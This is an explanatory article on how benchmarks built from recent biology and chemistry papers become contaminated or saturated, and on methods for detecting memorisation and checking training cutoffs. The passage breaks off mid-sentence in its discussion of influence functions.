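# Contamination and saturation in benchmarks built from recent biology and chemistry papers

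## How papers become test questions, and the ways a model can answer them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks of expert knowledge in biology, medicine and chemistry often draw on recent research papers. An expert reads a paper, picks out a finding and writes a question about it. These questions are hard, their answers can be checked, and new papers appear every day. But a system may have seen the answer before the test, which researchers call contamination. After a few years, the best systems may also all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation.

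These benchmarks test large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore answer questions in ordinary language. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, so a model with a January cutoff should know nothing of a paper published that June. Its developer can still connect it to a search engine. The same test can therefore be run closed-book, where the model answers without documents or web access, or open-book, where it has one or both.

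A model's score can change greatly depending on whether it can consult documents. In *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and partner institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three ways on 91 questions about biology papers. It answered 17.6% correctly closed-book, 70.3% with web search, and 78.9% with the researchers' own literature tool. In the two open-book runs, the model had to answer from what it retrieved or abstain, and abstentions counted as wrong. Since the model was the same throughout, access to documents explains the gap. It is much harder to tell how the model got 17.6% right without them.

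### From paper to item

An item is a question and its answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The source paper is the publication on which the item is based. Writing items can take a lot of work, as it did for LitQA3, a set of 168 items on biology papers within LABBench2, a collection of more than 1,900 research tasks for AI systems. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report that they hired experts who had, or were working towards, a PhD in biology or a related field, and had them proceed as follows.

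1. The expert chooses a paper, either from a stock that the makers supply or from their own reading.
2. The expert writes a question that a reader can answer only with that paper, and only by reasoning over its full text. The question must contain enough detail to identify the paper, because the model receives no link to it.
3. The expert makes sure that no other source contradicts the answer.
4. Other hired experts and the makers' own specialists review the item over several rounds of revision. They repeat the earlier checks, and confirm that the answer is correct and that it does appear in the source.

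Steps 2 and 3 are claims about the entire literature. No reviewer can read all of it, so in practice these claims depend on what the experts know and how well they search.

LitQA3 consists of open-response questions, which the model answers in free text. Its predecessor, LitQA2, was multiple-choice, and *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail how writers drafted its questions. They used papers from the previous 36 months and asked about results that could not be learned from the title and abstract, preferably obscure intermediate findings. Each question had to require some reasoning, so a sentence copied from the paper was not enough. For the wrong options, or distractors, writers often used other material from the same paper, such as a second gene. They tested drafts on ChatGPT, with logging disabled,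 to see whether the model could already answer them, and searched Google Scholar to see whether the decisive statement came up immediately. The team then removed any question that an AI system or a human could answer from another source.

A minority of LitQA3's items are reworded LitQA2 questions. Most of LitQA2 has been public since 2024, so the models may have been more familiar with those items than with the rest.

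### What the main benchmarks are for

Jakub Lála and colleagues created LitQA in 2023 to test PaperQA, a system that searches the literature and answers from the papers it finds. To measure retrieval, they needed questions the model couldn't answer from its training data. According to Edison Scientific's *aviary.litqa*, the documentation for running the test, the 50 original questions came from papers published after September 2021, GPT-4's training cutoff.

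Skarlinski and colleagues expanded the set in two stages to the 248 questions of LitQA2 and replaced the fixed date with the 36-month window. The window runs back from the day a question is written, regardless of any model's training cutoff. For a question written in spring 2024, it reaches back to spring 2021, before even GPT-4's cutoff. Each later generation of models has also had the chance to train on more of the source papers. A question can therefore be newer than one model's training data but not newer than a later model's.

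LitQA2 was released in July 2024 as part of LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, by FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that aims to automate scientific research. In the announcement, *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) objected that most science tests of the time measured knowledge. The 2,457 LAB-Bench questions were meant to measure whether a model can do a researcher's work: find information in papers, databases and supplementary files, read figures and tables, manipulate DNA sequences, deal with laboratory protocols and plan the cloning of genes. Rodriques considered human-level scores across the whole set necessary but not sufficient for a useful AI collaborator. In the first round of testing, however, the models had no tools, so their LitQA2 scores were closed-book, although the test was designed for open-book use. The human participants could use anything except AI chatbots.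 FutureHouse held back 20% of the questions to watch for contamination, and LABBench2 has since succeeded LAB-Bench.

PubMedQA is older and turns papers into items almost mechanically. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) found that about 760,000 articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, have a question as their title. The title becomes the question, the abstract without its conclusion becomes the text the model reads, and the answer is yes, no or maybe. One item asks whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The abstract reports the condition in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others, so the correct answer is "yes". Two annotators labelled each of 1,000 items, one with access to the conclusion and one without, and discussed their disagreements. The benchmark was meant to test reasoning about research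 texts, especially the numbers in them.

*SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, includes a variant of PubMedQA called PubMedQA*, which keeps the questions and answer key but leaves out the abstract. The model must find its own evidence, so the variant tests retrieval rather than reading.

Two other well-known benchmarks, ChemBench and GPQA, do not start from individual papers. ChemBench has 2,788 question-answer pairs in nine areas of chemistry, and *AgentSPEX* (2026) describes it as evaluating both knowledge and reasoning. GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A comparison in *ChemExplain* (2026) lists experts as the source of the correct answers in both. ChemExplain, itself a newer chemistry benchmark, derives each answer from an explanatory passage in a paper.

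GPQA's writers wanted questions that were "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34% with unrestricted web access, after spending more than half an hour on average, compared with 65% for specialists and 25% for blind guessing. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had a similar aim for *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. They asked experts for questions that a quick internet search would not answer and rejected any that leading models already got right. They wrote that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on academic questions with definite answers.

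### Five routes to one right answer

Here is a test question about an invented gene, based on an invented paper: "In cultured mouse kidney cells, how did knocking out the gene ORV5 change the length of the primary cilium?" Knocking out a gene means disabling it, and a primary cilium is a hair-like projection that a cell uses as a sensor. The options are that the cilia became about twice as long, became about half as long, stayed the same length or disappeared. The first is correct. The paper reports this result in one figure and one sentence of its main text, but not in its abstract. A model could arrive at the correct option in several ways.

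The model may have recalled the item from its training data. This can happen when a benchmark's makers post their questions and answer keys online and a developer collects that page, along with millions of others, for training. Such item contamination can let a model answer a question about cilia correctly without having learned anything else about them.

The model may instead have recalled the paper. In this case, called source exposure, the training data did not include the question but did include the article or a later review that repeats the finding. This is harder than recalling the question itself, because the model has to connect the question with a result that was worded differently in its training data. Most people would say that a human specialist who did the same knew the literature.

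If the test is open-book, the model may have looked the answer up by searching for the gene, opening the paper and reading the sentence. A search can also turn up the benchmark's own question and answer key, which is called search-time contamination. The model can then answer without reading the paper.

Fourth, a model can infer the answer from background knowledge. Suppose earlier work had shown that a close relative of ORV5 makes a protein that takes cilia apart. A model that knows this can infer that cells without ORV5 should have longer cilia, even if it has never seen the experiment. Background knowledge more often indicates the direction of an effect than its size, so this approach works better on questions that ask only whether the cilia are longer or shorter than on questions that ask for a measurement. LitQA2's focus on obscure intermediate findings probably makes such inference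 less effective without preventing it entirely.

Finally, the model may have guessed. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers and picks blindly among *m* options for the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. A model that knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test will score about 55%. If it can also rule out two implausible options on each of the rest, it will score about 70% without knowing any more of the findings. Rodriques saw something like this in LAB-Bench's cloning questions. Some models declined the hard questions and guessed at the easier ones, so they did better than chance on the questions they answered even though they couldn't work out any of the answers.

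A model can sometimes guess the answer to an open-response item, even without options to pick from. If the key to the ORV5 item accepts "longer", for example, there are only a handful of plausible answers. PubMedQA has a similar problem because it allows only three answers. The key is "yes" for 55.2% of its labelled items, so a program that always answers "yes" will score about 55%.

GPT-5.4 scored 17.6% closed-book on LitQA2 questions that the researchers had rewritten for free-text answers. The model could not look anything up or eliminate options, so its correct answers came from memory of the questions, memory of the papers, inference or lucky guesses. All four are plausible, given that the questions had been public for about two years, and the score does not distinguish between them.

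### When a route counts as cheating

Whether a route is legitimate depends on what the makers say the test measures. LitQA is meant to measure retrieval, so a model that finds the ORV5 paper and reads the right sentence has answered legitimately. GPQA is meant mainly to measure inference, so finding the answer online would defeat its purpose. A model that infers the answer to a LitQA question gets credit for retrieval it didn't do.

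| Route | LitQA (finding and reading papers) | PubMedQA (reasoning over a supplied abstract) | GPQA (expert reasoning that search cannot replace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the item | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| Recall of the paper | Leak: the model skips the search | Leak: the model already has the conclusion | Legitimate as background, unless a paper contains the whole answer |
| Lookup | The skill under test | Leak: the missing conclusion is in PubMed | Leak |
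| Inference from background knowledge | Leak: the model skips the search | Doubtful: the answer should come from the supplied data | The skill under test |
| Guessing | Noise | Noise | Noise |

ChemBench is hard to place in such a table because its questions test both knowledge and reasoning, and remembering a paper is a legitimate way to answer a question that tests only knowledge.

Even when lookup is the skill under test, an open-book score can reflect both how well a system searches and how good its collection of papers is. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of research tasks from the Allen Institute for AI, addresses this by providing search tools for its version of LitQA2 that return only papers from before 17 October 2024. Systems that use these tools all search the same collection, and papers published later cannot change the result. Because the collection contains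 scientific papers rather than web pages, it should also exclude most stray copies of the questions.

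## Remembering the question and remembering the paper

A model's training data can contain a paper without containing any benchmark question about it. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, searched those data for ANLI, a test of general English in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. In the first two rounds of the test, which use Wikipedia passages, they found the passage for 72% and 71% of the items. Only 1–4% of the longer statements, which annotators had written for the test, appeared word for word. Benchmarks made from biology papers are probably similar, since a published paper circulates much more widely than a question about it.

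### What each does to a score

Item contamination can raise scores even on questions that did not leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 further on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. With a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on the half it had seen and by 6.5 points on the other half. With a set of multi-step reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change, so the model had improved at these particular tests rather than at reasoning in general. Puzzles in one set resemble each other more than questions about unrelated biology papers do, so the gain on unseen questions would probably be smaller for a benchmark like LitQA.

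Source exposure can have a large effect too. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages from its 1,519 yes/no questions, and the six models they tested kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. (If chance is 50% and a model scores 90% with the passages, keeping 80% means scoring 82% without them.) They found no sign that the models had memorised the questions and concluded that the most likely explanation was biomedical knowledge. GPT-5.4 scored 17.6% on LitQA2 without documents, which suggests that such knowledge helps less when the questions concern obscure intermediate results and the answers are free text.

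A model may also have trained on a near-copy of a question, which is closer to the benchmark item than the paper is. For example, a student who has never seen the benchmark might read the ORV5 paper and make a flashcard that asks what happens to cilia in kidney cells without the gene. A model that trains on the flashcard has practically seen the item. Spiesberger and colleagues call such texts semantic duplicates. They searched for them in all of Olmo 3's post-training data, which is used to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and in 1% of the rest of its training data. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. They also estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are naturally occurring duplicates, and trained models on artificial ones at that rate. Scores rose by 10–11 points on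 reasoning problems that they had not duplicated. All the tests involved programming or puzzles, and the size of the effect in biology may well differ.

### Why removing the questions leaves the papers

Developers usually clean their training data by searching for the text of known benchmarks and deleting what matches. This search would miss the ORV5 paper, which shares a gene name and a few technical terms with the question but no long run of words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can also remain after the exact questions are deleted. For a biology finding, so could the preprint, the abstract, later reviews and database entries.

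A developer could in principle delete the source papers as well, but it would also have to find every other text that reports the same findings, and the deletions would remove knowledge that its users want. For PubMedQA, source exposure and item contamination are nearly the same thing, because its items consist of article titles and abstracts. A filter that deleted every item would delete the abstracts too.

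### Searching for the wording

In the most common check, the developer splits each benchmark question into overlapping n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and flags the question if enough of them appear in the training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3, while *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives 50 characters for GPT-4 and eight tokens (words or pieces of words) for Llama 3. The method requires access to the training data and misses questions that have been reworded or translated. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5%.

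Short runs cause the opposite problem, as an audit of QCBench shows. QCBench is a set of 350 chemistry calculations, and Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *QCBench*, compared it with about 5,000 texts from three other chemistry and science datasets that recent models might have trained on. They used n-grams together with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are even when they differ in places. With a minimum run of four words, the share of suspect questions depended almost entirely on how confident a match had to be:

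| Confidence threshold | Questions flagged | Share of QCBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 191 | 54.57% |
| 0.6 | 61 | 17.43% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 3.71% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.29% |

The matches were common chemistry phrases such as "what is the oxidation state of". Xie and colleagues checked the closest matches by hand and concluded that none was real contamination. That rules out meaningful overlap between QCBench and those three datasets, but it is weak evidence that the models hadn't seen the problems before, because Xie and colleagues took 250 of QCBench's 350 problems from existing benchmarks, including ChemBench.

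Prefix completion needs no access to the training data. The tester gives the model the beginning of a question and sees whether it continues with the original wording. An exact continuation of a long, unusual sentence is good evidence of memory, but not proof, because a model can sometimes complete a text that was not in its training data, as the title of *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* indicates. The method also misses a model that has learned the answer but not the phrasing.

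A variant hides one word of the question, or one of the answer options, and asks the model to fill the gap. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that this test flagged an average of 72.5% of sampled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, across six leading models. Random guessing would have flagged about 5%. But a model that knows the subject and the language can often work out a missing word without having memorised the question. In a similar test on items made of two sentences, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis at first got 43–70% exact matches, but most of these were words the model could copy from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and no benchmark stood out. The 72.5% is therefore better treated as an upper limit on memorisation than as an estimate of it.

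Some benchmark makers prepare for these searches by putting a canary, a long random string that should occur nowhere else, in their files. Developers can search for the canary and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce it, the benchmark's files were almost certainly in the model's training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of general tasks, has a canary in every task. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canaries work only if developers know about them and act on them. The canary is also lost when someone copies a question into a forum post without it, and no canary protects the source papers.

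### Changing the question

Paraphrase tests compare a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded ones. A model that remembers the wording should do worse on the reworded questions, while one that knows the subject should do about equally well on both. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, replacing the MMLU questions with indirect references to the same content lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in law and ethics, the subjects with the largest drops. Some of that drop may be because the indirect versions are harder to understand. Paraphrase tests also can't detect source exposure, because a model that learned the finding from the source paper will pass.

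Baranwal and Vyas combined several of these ideas to examine ChemPro, their set of 4,100 chemistry questions from school textbooks, online quizzes and an Indian entrance examination. As Baranwal and Vyas (2026) explain in *ChemPro*, they tested GPT-4o in four ways:

1. They cut questions off at various points, let the model finish them and measured how close the result was to the original.
2. They reworded questions and treated near-identical solutions as a sign of exposure.
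3. They altered numbers, units or formulas and treated a large change in the solution after a small edit as a sign of rote memory.
4. They wrote new questions on the same concepts and treated similar responses as a possible sign of memory.

Together the probes suggested possible exposure for about 8% of the material, or some 330 questions. This figure is hard to interpret, because the last three probes can flag competence as memory. A good chemist would also give the same solution to a reworded question. And if an edit doubles the mass of a reactant, the correct answer may double as well, whereas a model that had memorised the original would be more likely to repeat the old answer. But the examination papers and textbooks are public, so GPT-4o may also have seen far more than 8% of the questions without the probes detecting it. A separate n-gram comparison found that only six ChemPro questions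 overlapped with other benchmarks, but that is weak evidence of what was in GPT-4o's training data.

### Statistical tests for membership

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. Text from the training data should on average look more probable to the model than comparable text that it has never processed. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes two ways to use this. One is to compute perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text as a whole, and flag texts where it is unusually low. The other, Min-k%, looks only at the least probable tokens:

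Min-k% = (1/|*E*|) × Σ log *p*(token | preceding text), summed over *E*, the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probability.

With *k* at 20, the score for a sentence about ORV5 would depend mainly on its surprising parts, such as the gene's name and the result. If the model gives even those a high probability, it may have seen the sentence. The signal is faint, however, because models usually go through their training data only once, as *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, and some sentences are easy to predict without having seen them.

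A high Min-k% score may also come from a model's familiarity with a benchmark's source text rather than with the benchmark itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied a refined version of Min-k% to the larger OLMo 3 model, and the two ANLI rounds with Wikipedia passages scored highest. Their search of the training data suggested that the model was familiar with Wikipedia, not with ANLI. The same could happen with any biology item that includes a passage from its source paper, as PubMedQA's items do.

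Testers can strengthen the signal by pooling many items. In a method called dataset inference, they compute several such scores for a whole benchmark and for a reference set that the model is known not to have seen, then test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this and two other methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. Dataset inference wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on two benchmarks, probably because the reference questions differed from the suspect ones in style or difficulty. It also failed to flag any of the seven medical models that had trained on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

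A result of "no evidence of contamination" may therefore mean only that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a rough formula for the smallest contaminated share that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, if it raises a false alarm 5% of the time:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e* is the average difference in score between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. With LitQA3's 168 items and an *e* of 0.5, about 38% of the items would have to be in the training data for the test to detect contamination reliably. If only a quarter were there, the test would miss the contamination about half the time. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is unreliable for small samples, so these numbers are only a guide. They also planted benchmark questions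 in the training data of a small model and found exact copies easier to detect than paraphrases. Unfortunately, developers' own filters also remove exact copies best.

### Asking the model to recite the paper

None of these tests is designed to show whether a model knows the source paper. One way to try is to ask the model, as Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did for *AgentIdeaBench*, a benchmark in which models propose research hypotheses in biology, chemistry, medicine and two other fields. They wanted to rule out that models did well by remembering the papers behind the benchmark's topics, so they asked 21 models to recite each paper's background and reference list, and compared the answers with the real text using ROUGE-L.

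ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. In its usual form, if that sequence has *L* words and the two texts have *a* and *b* words, the score is 2*L*/(*a* + *b*). It runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. The mean score for the background sections was 0.014, and 91% of the models reported the paper as unknown. For the reference lists, the figures were 0.060 and 79%. The oldest model scored 0.17 by making up references, so a score above zero does not necessarily show that a model remembers the paper.

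These results make it very unlikely that the models had memorised the papers' wording, but the models may still have learned some of the findings. Suppose the ORV5 paper contains the sentence "Loss of ORV5 doubled the length of the primary cilium". A model that answers "Without ORV5, primary cilia grew to twice their normal length" is correct but scores only 0.2, because the longest shared sequence is two words. The answer "Loss of ORV5 halved the length of the primary cilium" is wrong but scores 0.9. A model can also learn a result from a review and be unable to identify the original paper. For AgentIdeaBench, the training cutoffs are better evidence that the models hadn't learned the findings, because nearly all the cutoffs precede the papers.

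Withholding the paper and asking for the finding is more informative. *CGBench* (2025) does this in one experiment on clinical genetics. Its items come from ClinGen, a database in which experts grade the published evidence on whether a genetic variant causes disease. Normally the model reads the paper and assigns the grade. In the experiment, *CGBench* replaced the paper's full text with its PubMed number to test whether the model was using the paper at all. A correct grade without the text doesn't necessarily come from memory of that paper. *CGBench* suggests that a model may already know from the wider literature how experts classify the variant.

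### Cleaning the data before training

Developers are in a better position than outside testers, because they can compare their data with the benchmarks before training. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) did so for *MegaScience*, a collection of science questions for training models. They wanted to catch the rewordings that n-gram filters miss, and checked their questions against 13 benchmarks, including ChemBench, PubMedQA, GPQA and MedQA. The procedure had three steps:

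1. A program converts every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the five benchmark questions nearest to each training question.
2. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the training question alongside each of the five and judges whether the two are paraphrases.
3. If any of the five pairs is, the training question goes.

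Fan and colleagues applied this to questions they had extracted from university textbooks. It removed about a quarter of those in biology and medicine:

| Subject | Questions before | Questions after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 109,192 | 81,638 | 25% |
| Biology | 70,102 | 52,850 | 25% |
| Chemistry | 37,890 | 32,157 | 15% |
| Mathematics | 444,126 | 424,714 | 4% |

They also ran it on three public training sets whose makers had already used n-gram filters. It found another 19,000 leaked questions in the first, 66,000 in the second and 164,000 in the third, Nemotron-Science. Those 164,000 made up more than a quarter of the distinct questions in Nemotron-Science.

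Some of these may be false alarms. Each training question gets five chances to match, so a judge that wrongly matched 5% of unrelated pairs would remove about 23% of clean questions if its errors were independent. The low figure for mathematics shows that the judge was not that lenient in every subject, but it may have been less strict with short factual questions, which are common in medicine. Two textbook authors can also write nearly the same question about a well-known disease without copying a benchmark. Removing such a question is still sensible, because training on it could inflate benchmark scores.

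The effect on scores was modest. Fan and colleagues trained the same small model on each set before and after cleaning and averaged its results over 14 benchmarks. The largest drop was from 55.3% to 53.7%. The average fell by less than half a point for two other sets and rose slightly for one. Cleaning also left the model with fewer questions to learn from, so some of the drop may not be due to contamination.

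Even a flawless version of this procedure would not prevent source exposure, because it compares questions only with other questions. The textbooks and papers that contain the answers stay in the training data.

### Should a model be allowed to know the paper?

Many researchers would not want to remove the papers, since human experts learn from them too. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, accepts that models may have seen some of its papers. It argues that this matters little because the questions require finding and combining evidence across a long document. It adds that a model, like a human researcher, can come across a paper without understanding it.

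This argument holds for tests that give the model the paper and for tests that claim only to measure knowledge. It fails when a benchmark's makers claim to measure reasoning about results that are new to the model. To test whether a student can interpret data, an examiner uses data the student hasn't seen. If the ORV5 paper was in the training data, a correct answer may show that the model remembers the literature well, which is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model could have predicted the result.

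Source exposure also makes comparisons between models less fair. A newer model may score higher than an older one only because its training data included more of the source papers. Human experts have also read different papers, but an examiner can ask them which ones. For most commercial models, only the developer can check what was in the training data.

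## Whether a publication date after the training cutoff rules out memory

Since outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, many benchmark makers rely on dates instead. They write questions from papers that came out after the model's training cutoff, and argue as follows:

1. The paper came out after the cutoff.
2. The training data therefore did not contain its finding.
3. A model that answers correctly without searching is therefore not remembering the finding.

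Suppose a model has a January training cutoff and a journal publishes the ORV5 paper in June. The later publication date doesn't by itself rule out memory, because each step in the argument that it does can fail.

### When the finding became public

A finding is often public before its journal publication date. The ORV5 team may have posted a preprint the previous October, and shown the longer cilia on a conference poster before that. The model's training data could include either. An earlier paper by the same group can also reveal the answer, for example if it reported the same effect in kidney cells from another strain of mouse.

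Preprints are the easiest of these to detect. For *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) built 25 data-analysis tasks from biomedical papers first published between July and September 2026. They dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print, and dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. They also found that databases sometimes list 1 January when the exact date is missing. With a June cutoff, that error would make a September paper appear to predate the cutoff.

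A new document can also repeat an old fact. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) uses questions written from drug labels, clinical trial records and treatment guidelines released between January 2024 and February 2025. One question asks for the starting dose of the leukaemia drug Iclusig, which is 45 mg once a day. US regulators first approved the drug in 2012, at the same starting dose. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing new documents cannot fully exclude contamination, because biomedical knowledge is cumulative. Memory matters less in their test than in a closed-book one, though, because they gave the models the relevant text with each question.

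### What a stated cutoff covers

Some cutoffs are only estimates. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, tested whether six models could predict new clinical trials, but had only approximate cutoffs for four of the models. Researchers also give different cutoffs for the same model. Bhattarai and colleagues assumed a December 2023 cutoff for all four models they tested, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, give Gemini 2.0 Flash a cutoff of August 2024. If the later date is right, more than half of the 13-month period that Bhattarai and colleagues chose came before that model's cutoff.

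Even when a model's training cutoff is exact, the model may have seen later material. The cutoff usually describes the raw text that a model learns from first, and the post-training data, such as answers written by specialists, can be newer. Li and colleagues therefore caution that published cutoffs do not prove that a model never saw a finding. A company can also update a commercial model without announcing the change, or connect the model to a search tool that the tester does not know about.

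Testers can avoid most of these problems by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers that make up the model. Those numbers do not change after release, so they cannot contain anything that became public later. Siu and colleagues treat a model's release date as the latest its cutoff could be. A tester who uses only findings first made public after that date can be nearly certain of step 2. However, the test must leave out papers from the months between cutoff and release, and it does not directly measure closed commercial models.

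### Findings that a model can guess

Step 3 fails if the model can answer without having seen the finding. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens with a shortlist of 2,131 papers, all published after the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. They gave the model a neutral question about each paper, without data or tools, and asked it to predict the result and report whether it already knew the finding. GPT-6 Sol reported not knowing 85% of the findings. Yet when a paper found an effect, the model predicted both its direction and its statistical significance correctly 83% of the time. When a paper gave a numerical estimate with a 95% confidence interval, the model's prediction fell inside the interval 52% of the time.

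Memory probably does not explain these results. GPT-6 Sol did about equally well on papers from July, August and September. It also matched only 16% of the results in papers that found no effect. A model that remembered the papers would have got those right too. GPT-6 Sol seems to have relied on sensible expectations instead. About 94% of the papers with a classifiable result found an effect, and earlier research often suggests the direction of an effect.

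The model correctly predicted 97% of the effects in papers on a US database of drug side effects, but only 62% in studies that used genetic variants to look for causes of disease. All the shortlisted papers reanalysed existing data, so laboratory findings such as the one about ORV5 may be harder to predict. When choosing their 25 tasks, Li and colleagues gave lower priority to findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted. Eight models still passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without any data.

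If a paper is certainly new to a model, a correct answer can't come from memory of that paper, but it may still come from memory of older ones. For example, the model could infer the effect of losing ORV5 from what it had learned about a related gene.

### How freshness expires

As with LitQA2, a question can be new to one model but not to a later one. The same can happen among models that are in use at the same time. The cutoffs that Li and colleagues list for their eight models run from September 2025 to June 2026:

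| Model | Weights | Stated cutoff | Could its training data include a paper from mid-February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | September 2025 | No |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open | November 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | December 2025 | No |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | January 2026 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | March 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 30 April 2026 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 18 May 2026 | Yes |
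| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | June 2026 | Yes |

A benchmark made from February papers could therefore favour all four closed models over all four open ones, even if the two groups were equally capable. Li and colleagues avoided this by using only papers from July 2026 onwards. Their tasks will lose this advantage when the team tests a model with a cutoff after September 2026, and the team would then have to build new ones from newer papers.

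### Looking for a drop at the cutoff

If a model does well on older papers because it remembers them, its accuracy should be lower on papers published after its training cutoff. Researchers have often treated this drop as a sign of contamination, and some have treated its absence as reassuring. Zhang and colleagues examined whether either reading is justified, using papers in mathematics and physics but not biology or chemistry.

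Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 papers from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions, each with a single answer that took at least five steps to reach. A second model removed trivial and duplicate questions. After human checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread about evenly over the months. The researchers tested eight models without web search, two each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' training cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025.

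On average, accuracy rose after the cutoff. In physics it rose for all eight models, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. In mathematics it rose for six and fell for two, Llama 3.3 70B (by 5.2 points) and o3-mini (by 3.5). The mean change over the 16 combinations of model and subject was +2.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although all the models answered the same questions. If the later questions were easier, they would have raised every model's score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may include more trivial results.

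### The same papers with words left out

Next, Zhang and colleagues made fill-in-the-blank questions, hiding five meaningful terms in each paper's abstract. They did this for 400 of their own papers and for the papers behind RealMath, an earlier mathematics benchmark. A language model judged whether each answer matched the hidden term. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff for all six models:

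| Model | Papers | Accuracy before cutoff | Change after cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | RealMath | 48.1% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RealMath | 33.9% | −3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RealMath | 45.1% | −3.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Zhang and colleagues' own | 40.0% | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Zhang and colleagues' own | 34.2% | −1.5 |
| o4-mini | Zhang and colleagues' own | 49.7% | −0.7 |

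The last three drops are small. With 2,000 blanks, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points in either direction. On one of the two measures of overlap in wording, Llama 4 Scout improved slightly. All six models scored lower at filling in the blanks, which is more persuasive than any single drop. Still, newer abstracts may contain more new terminology, which would be harder to fill in even for a model that had memorised nothing.

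The comparison that best isolates the effect of wording uses LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems with known release dates. Earlier work had found a clear drop in performance on problems released after the training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the method of solution. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both shown the drop on the original problems, but neither showed a clear one on the rewritten versions. A similar test on multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia gave a less clear result. Rewording the questions turned GPT-4's 1.0-point drop into a 2.8-point gain, but only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

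### Tracing an answer to its paper

Zhang and colleagues suspected that rewriting made it harder for the models to connect a question with a paper they had trained on. To check, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's tendency to give a certain answer. The influence of a document *z* is approximately

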